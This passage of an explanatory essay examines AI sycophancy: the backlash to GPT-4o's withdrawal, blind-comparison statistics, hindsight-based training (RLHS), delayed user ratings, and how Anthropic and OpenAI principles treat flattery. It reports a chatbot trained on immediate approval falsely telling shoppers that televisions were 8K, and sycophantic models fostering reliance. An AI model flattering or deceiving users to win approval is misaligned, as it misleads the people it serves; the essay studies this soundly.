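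Keeman and Keeman offer another explanation, which is that GPT-4o's replies varied more and people remembered the best ones. Their data don't support this very well. The standard deviation of the empathy scores was only slightly higher for GPT-4o (0.73) than for GPT-5-mini (0.63), and it was highest for o4-mini (0.81), which nobody campaigned to save. They reply that few people chatted with o4-mini. But when the median score is already 9 out of 10, extra variation comes mostly from worse replies.

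Users can also be wrong about whether a model has changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that members reported "personality drift" even when the model version hadn't changed. Some of them may have been right, because companies adjust models without renaming them, but others may have had a bad day or worded a message differently.

A better test would start with what users said. Researchers could show people pairs of replies, vary the emojis, jokes and formatting independently, and ask which reply seems more empathetic. If those cues changed people's answers but not EmpathyC's scores, EmpathyC would be failing to measure what users valued. If they changed neither, the complaint would need another explanation, such as the loss of a familiar companion.

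### A blind comparison

If people preferred GPT-4o only because they were used to it or resented its removal, its advantage should shrink when they don't know which model they are reading. The data company Surge AI ran such a test after GPT-5 came out. It paid 490 evaluators to write personal messages, such as requests for sensitive advice or complaints about their day. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both replied, and the company randomly labeled them "Model A" and "Model B" in each of 850 conversations. The evaluators judged 13 aspects of each reply and then chose the better reply.

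Participants in the blind comparison preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and rated the other 9% as ties. They saw some degree of sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's. They found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent and less robotic, though they called both models robotic more than half the time. Many liked GPT-5's offers to continue the conversation, which made GPT-4o seem dismissive by comparison.

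Surge AI concludes that evaluators showed a "clear preference" for GPT-4o. The numbers don't support that. GPT-4o won about 408 conversations and GPT-5 about 366, so 774 had a winner. If people had no preference overall, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two totals would be the square root of 774, or about 28:

z = (408 − 366) / √774 = 42 / 27.8 ≈ 1.5

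Chance alone would produce a lead at least this large, for one model or the other, about 13% of the time. Even that figure depends on treating the conversations as independent, although many evaluators took part in more than one, and someone who likes emojis in one conversation will probably like them in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size, Surge AI would have needed about 2,700 conversations with a winner.

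The test still makes a large overall preference for either model very unlikely. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 53% of the comparisons, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Among paid evaluators discussing personal matters, GPT-5 wasn't the disaster that the posts described. But the average could hide strong opposing preferences. If half the evaluators always preferred GPT-4o and half always preferred GPT-5, the result would look much the same as if everyone were nearly indifferent.

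Surge AI sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, so it benefits if they believe such tests reveal what their own measures miss. It paid for the study itself and says no AI lab was involved. The method is sound within its limits, but the evaluators weren't choosing a model for long-term use. People in the warmth trial came to like colder models better over a month, so a comparison of first replies may also have favoured GPT-4o.

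### Why hidden names don't hide a familiar style

A regular user may recognise GPT-4o from its emojis and opening compliments, even when its name is hidden. VentureBeat reports that the anonymous developer of a public website for blind voting between GPT-4o and GPT-5 told both models to write short replies without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which".

This makes the models harder to recognise, but it also removes part of what people may have liked, so they are judging something other than the model's character. Leaving the style in would mean the comparison was not fully blind for regular users. A slight majority of those who posted their results from the website had preferred GPT-5. That could reflect the plainer format, or people may have been keener to share a result that surprised them.

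Names influence how readers judge a text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared people who read literary texts with and without correct labels saying whether a person or an AI had written them. The labels shifted judgements towards the human's work by roughly the equivalent of a rise from 43% to 57%.

Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't always make judges impartial. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight unlabelled answers to each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias slightly, by about 0.09 positions. The models may simply have ranked the answers by the standards they followed when writing, and because the judges were AI models, the result is only an analogy for how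 people compare answers.

### How to isolate familiarity

The effect of past exposure is hard to isolate because GPT-4o's fans chose to use it. A year of use may have made them like it, or they may have kept using it because they already liked it. A researcher can separate these explanations by randomly assigning which model each person gets used to.

Suppose a developer has two new models, Maple and Birch, that nobody outside the company has tried. Half of a group of volunteers use Maple for a month, and the other half use Birch. Everyone then chooses between the two models' replies to the same messages. Half of the Maple users and half of the Birch users see which model wrote each reply. The table shows invented results for the share of choices that went to Maple.

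| | Names hidden | Names visible |
|---|---|---|
| Used Maple for a month | 64% | 72% |
| Used Birch for a month | 44% | 40% |

With names hidden, Maple's average across the two groups is 54%, a slight advantage that doesn't depend on which model people are used to. The gap between the groups is 20 points. Exposure moves the groups in opposite directions, so a month with either model adds about 10 points to its share among its own users. When the names are visible, the gap grows to 32 points, so seeing the familiar name adds another 6 points. Maple's average also rises to 56%, which would mean that its name is slightly more appealing to everyone.

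Real results would probably mix several patterns, but each has a different meaning.

| Pattern | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Both groups prefer Maple equally, with or without names | People like something in Maple's replies, and familiarity matters little |
| Each group prefers the model it used, even with names hidden | A month of exposure has changed which replies people like |
| Each group prefers the model it used, but only with names visible | People are loyal to a name or an identity, not to the replies |
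| Both groups move towards Maple when they see the names | Maple's name or reputation helps it |
| Every share is close to 50% | The models are about equally popular on average, though individuals may still differ |

The second pattern would need a follow-up, because a month's use can also teach people to appreciate a real strength. Maple's users might have learned that its cautious wording is usually justified. To check, the researcher could include some replies that give poor advice in Maple's style. If Maple's users preferred these too, they would be responding to the style. Using the same prepared messages for everyone also prevents people from getting better replies from Maple just because they have learned how to phrase requests for it, which seems likely from the logs of early habits.

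After making their choices, people should also guess which model wrote each unlabelled reply. *Pron vs Prompt* (2024) used a similar idea to study whether literary experts learned to recognise GPT-4's writing as they read more of it. If only the volunteers who guessed correctly preferred their own model, recognition would be the more likely cause. If those who guessed wrongly also preferred their own model, its style may have become easier for them to read without their noticing. People who guess well may differ from the others in other ways, so this comparison would be weaker than the randomised ones.

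If each person makes one choice, about 100 people in each of the four cells would usually be enough to detect the 20-point gap. Detecting that names had widened the gap by 12 points would take about 540 people per cell. To avoid survivorship bias, the developer should also follow up with people who stop using their model during the month.

Nobody can now run this trial on the version of GPT-4o whose withdrawal people protested. In February 2026, OpenAI removed the API version closest to it, and the company plans to shut down the remaining standard text versions on 14 January 2027. But a developer can still run the trial on a current model before retiring that model, using volunteers who have tried neither it nor its successor. The developer could then separately survey long-standing users about what they would miss.

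## Alternatives to optimising for immediate approval

To get a better-informed opinion than an immediate rating, a developer could ask the pottery teacher to judge a reply again after the fund has decided on her letter. The developer could also write down in advance how the model should treat people like her, or let her choose the model's manner.

### Judging a reply after its consequences

People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects the guess. Suppose a teacher's letter has a 20% chance of success as it stands and a 50% chance if she adds a budget. If the model praises the letter, she sends it unchanged and believes her chance is 80%. If the model criticises the missing budget, she adds one and correctly believes her chance is 50%. If she rates each reply by the chance she thinks she has, she will rate the praise higher, but someone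 who knew the true chances would prefer the criticism.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call judgements made before people see the results foresight, and judgements made afterwards hindsight. Training on foresight rewards a model for raising people's expectations, even if the results don't match. Training on hindsight removes that reward, because raising expectations doesn't improve the results.

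Waiting for real results would be slow, and would mean letting people act on bad advice. RLHS, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has AI models act out the consequences instead. In the main experiment, the setting is a shop:

1. A simulated customer who needs a particular feature asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see each product's features and the customer can't.
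2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A simulator reveals whether the purchase has the feature the customer needed.
4. Knowing this, the simulated customer compares two such encounters and picks the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on about 10,000 of these choices.

Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on choices made without step 3. They scored customers' outcomes on a measure they called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

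When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, simulated customers' satisfaction rose throughout training, but their true utility fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, and none of the three available was 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them were, while the one trained with hindsight said that none were.

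Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, half with each. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
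| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who stopped there would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. This is good evidence that asking users later can reveal something that asking them immediately misses. But the researchers told participants what to shop for, and the consequences of a model's character are seldom as clear as whether a television has 8K resolution.

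The benefit may not carry over to flattery, either. Learning not to mislead shoppers had little effect on the model's score on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better. The original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate feedback 70.0% and the hindsight version 66.7%.

The simulator is another weak point. Liang and colleagues are right that its mistakes don't encourage deception, because the chatbot can't influence them, but those mistakes can still train the chatbot to behave badly. If the simulator assumed that funds never mind a missing budget, hindsight feedback would always favour the praising reply. To judge candour, a simulator would have to predict whether the teacher would revise her letter or give up on it, which is much harder than looking up a screen resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate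 simulations.

### Asking real people later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) had people rate replies from their own conversations twice, once at the time and once later, without using a simulator. Some changed their ratings after trying the advice, and others after checking it with another model, a website or another person, or after recalling what they had needed. The clearest systematic change was in trust.

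The changes were concentrated in particular conversations, so a developer might not need to ask again about every reply. It could choose conversations in which the user was about to act on the answer. Some results also arrive quickly. For example, people who ran code from a model knew within minutes whether it worked.

Slower results are hard to study because luck affects them too. Suppose candid feedback raises the success rate of grant applications from 30% to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a developer would need results from almost 1,400 applicants for each version of the model. If only a quarter of people answered a message sent weeks later, the developer would have to contact about 5,500 for each version. Those who answered might also be unrepresentative, since people who have just won a grant are probably more willing to talk about it.

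Later judgements also need a comparison group, because people's lives change for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single chatbot session meant to change how people thought about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 in the control group. A developer who had surveyed only the chatbot's users might have credited it with the whole 9.84 points, nearly four times the difference between the groups. That difference had also shrunk since the first week, so the result depended on when people were surveyed.

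Hindsight can also mislead because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. If the fund ran out of money and rejected everyone, the teacher might blame the candid model for wasting her afternoon.

Between the two ratings, people may also learn things that have nothing to do with consequences. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of messages encouraging healthier behaviour, participants ranked messages before and after learning how each kind was produced. The average rank of messages from a language model alone worsened from 3.49 to 4.12, where 1 is the best. Messages chosen by an algorithm that learned from experience improved from 7.23 to 6.64. These changes were unrelated to how helpful people had found the messages during the study, and nobody returned to their original ranking. A developer who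 asks for a second rating should therefore tell people what happened, but not which model gave the advice.

### Two sets of written principles

Even a well-run follow-up can't cover every conversation, and sometimes nobody learns the consequences. Written principles let a developer decide beforehand what the model should do when a user's wishes and interests may differ. Anthropic's constitution and the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec both reject immediate approval as the goal.

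Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. The constitution's test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which depends on what they are trying to do. Claude can write the pottery teacher's application every year if she just wants the money. If she has mentioned wanting to get better at writing applications, Askell and colleagues would want Claude to take that into account.

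OpenAI gives more weight to what people tell the model. It wants its models to serve what people value, and it treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of that. Earlier conversations and stored memories also count as evidence of a person's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the model shouldn't generalise too far from this history or let it override the details of a request. The teacher's request last month for gentle feedback on a poem, for example, is weak evidence of what she wants for a grant letter.

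Both documents warn against a model that decides what a user "really" wants, but they differ in how they try to prevent it. Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's judgement. Askell and colleagues want Claude to base that judgement on what people have long recognised about good and bad company, including that flattery and encouraging isolation are corrosive and that moralising is disrespectful. OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. Users can't override the highest level, but they can explicitly override user-level principles, and even an implied wish can override weaker defaults. Mowshowitz calls this a contrast between an ethics of rules and an ethics of character.

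The difference hardly matters in easy cases. If the teacher asks a model only to fix her commas, either document would support fixing them, mentioning the missing budget and leaving the decision to her. But suppose she writes, "Only tell me what's good about it. I can't face criticism today." The instruction is clear, the deadline is tomorrow, and she doesn't know the budget is missing. OpenAI wants the model to consider how she might respond to an overlooked consequence, and Anthropic wants Claude to consider her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Both are reasons to mention the budget, but her instruction and her right to run her own affairs are reasons not to. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases like this.

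Principles can also reintroduce immediate approval as a goal. Askell and colleagues want people to leave conversations "feeling better off". But people who used the sycophantic model in the three-week trial also felt better afterwards, so the feeling doesn't show that Claude has met the standard. Testing the constitution's wider aim, a positive effect on the person's life, would require delayed evidence, which is hard to collect.

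A model may not follow its principles. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition of its Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude. A developer that adopts a principle against flattery therefore needs to test whether its model follows it, and be willing to act on the results. OpenAI, for example, has promised to let bad behaviour block a launch.

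### Checking the principles with the public

Companies can ask whether people agree with such principles, and Anthropic tried this early. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers gathered public preferences on Polis, an online platform for deliberation, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it.

*Collective alignment* (2025) is OpenAI's largest published exercise of this kind. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about how a model should behave. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and rank the same replies according to it.

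People agreed with this automated ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty, but lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Where people disagreed with the ranking, OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, the company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. In the review, it also weighed risks that participants hadn't considered, such as large-scale manipulation.

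The 80% agreement is reassuring but hard to interpret. Two people who ranked the replies at random would agree on half of all pairs, so if the figure counts pairs, the baseline is 50%. OpenAI also points out that its reasoning model had already learned from data about human preferences. It might have agreed with people almost as often without reading the Model Spec. Running the same model with no document, or with a deliberately bad one, would have shown how much the principles contributed.

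As OpenAI acknowledges, participants judged replies soon after reading them, with little time to deliberate and without weighing one principle against another. If immediate judgements favour flattery, a check that relies on them can't show whether people would endorse a principle against it. The prompts also weren't the participants' own, which may have made candour easier to approve of. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

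Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes more recent talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these talks might inform Claude's constitution. The participants think about character professionally and can offer reasons that a survey would miss, but they weren't speaking for Claude's users. Anthropic also interviewed 81,000 users, but didn't ask whether they agreed with the constitution.

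Frazier (2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of randomly selected citizens. Random selection would include people who had never volunteered for a study or protested about a model. If the members had several weeks, they could examine evidence about later effects before voting, which OpenAI's participants couldn't do. But a council of a few dozen people would produce one set of principles for everyone, and some users would have good reasons to want different ones.

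### Letting users choose the character

If a setting lets users choose the model's manner, the developer doesn't have to find one that suits everyone. When 60 users want praise and 40 want criticism, any single manner disappoints some of them, but a setting could give all 100 what they ask for. People also seem to like having this control, since participants in *PRISM-X* preferred personalisation based on their explicit judgements.

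OpenAI added selectable personalities to ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, as Jayasiriwardene and colleagues note, and some other services offer ready-made characters. Users can also write custom instructions, which are standing requests such as "be blunt about my drafts". These allow more precise choices than a preset, though people often need trial and error to get the manner they want. In products that other businesses build on Claude, users may not have a choice, because Anthropic lets those businesses set Claude's manner within limits and prevent users from changing it.

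Figures on how many people use personality settings are hard to find, and without them, data on which personalities people choose can mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users choose a personality and 70 of them pick "supportive". The developer might report that 70% of people who chose a personality wanted support. But they are only 7% of all users, and 90% still have the developer's default. OpenAI offers custom personalities partly because no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, but it also calls defaults "powerful".

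A setting can also let people choose flattery, knowingly or not. One of the eight sliders that Jayasiriwardene and colleagues offered was labelled "Subservience", so a user could directly ask for a more submissive chatbot. The effect of a label such as "friendly" is less obvious. Warmth training can make a model less accurate, so someone who picked a friendly version for its jokes might get worse answers about their health without being warned.

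A developer could reduce this problem by letting users set tone and candour separately. The pottery teacher could then ask for a gentle manner without also asking the model to keep quiet about the budget. People in the slider study often changed their minds once they saw how a personality behaved, so it would also help to show her two replies to one of her own drafts before she chose, although she might still choose the one that praises her.

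Having the model work out a user's preferences automatically may not help much. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions personalised through memory or a survey. People found all the chatbots more useful over repeated sessions, and personalisation didn't speed this up. In the first session, people were less inclined to take advice from the personalised versions than from the ordinary one, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Users couldn't choose a personality for these versions, so the results are only indirect evidence about personality settings. They do suggest that developers shouldn't assume a model fits someone better just because it has more information about them.

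### Who should decide

If the teacher has seen the alternatives and still chooses the flattering version, it isn't obvious that anyone should stop her. Adults often choose comfort over improvement, such as when they hire an encouraging piano teacher or show a first draft to the friend who will love it. Someone who writes for pleasure may lose nothing by hearing that her poems are wonderful.

People who defend her choice can add that developers are poor guardians. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to describe an addictive trait as care, and one that fears lawsuits has a reason to describe excessive caution as concern for wellbeing. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives a related example in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. Facebook told investors in 2012 that it was "built to accomplish a social mission",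 and users and employees felt betrayed once its profit motives and ethical lapses became clear. Experts without a product to sell also make mistakes. Most of the researchers who made predictions for Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were wrong about how an ordinary chatbot would affect people's decisions.

The opposing argument is that a choice is evidence only about what the person knew when choosing. Someone can accept this without claiming to know better than the user. The 54.6% of people who chose a sycophantic model after three turns knew how it felt to talk to, but not that longer use could make them nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, this shift appeared early and went together with feeling understood, rather than with greater certainty about what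 to do. A user would probably experience the shift as liking the model, and so have no reason to see it as a drawback.

A defender of choice could answer that some people would welcome the shift, because a model is available at three in the morning and not everyone has a kind sister. That may well be true, and researchers could test this by telling people about the effect and letting them choose again.

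A longer trial could test both positions. Volunteers would choose between a flattering and a candid model on the first day, then use each for a month in random order. Researchers would then show them what had happened to their work and relationships while they used each model, and let them choose again. Before the trial, the developer's staff would predict each volunteer's final choice from a description of them.

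If 85% of the people who first chose flattery chose it again, it would be hard to argue that they had wanted it only out of ignorance. If most of them switched, someone who defends letting users choose would have to accept that first choices are a poor guide to what people value. The company would have little basis for overruling its users if its staff predicted people's final choices no better than people's own first choices did. Someone outside the company should decide which results the volunteers see, because a developer could get the answer it wanted by showing only the failures.

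Warning people about flattery may not be enough to protect those who choose it, though. Warning labels lowered users' trust in a sycophantic model but did not detectably reduce its influence. The teacher might select "supportive", knowing the praise is automatic, and still come to believe her letter is ready.

The case for leaving the choice to the teacher is also weaker when it harms other people. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect people's decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". A grant letter fits that description, but a quarrel with her sister only partly does. If an affirming model made the teacher less willing to apologise, as Cheng and colleagues found it can, her sister would be affected without having had any say in the model's setting.
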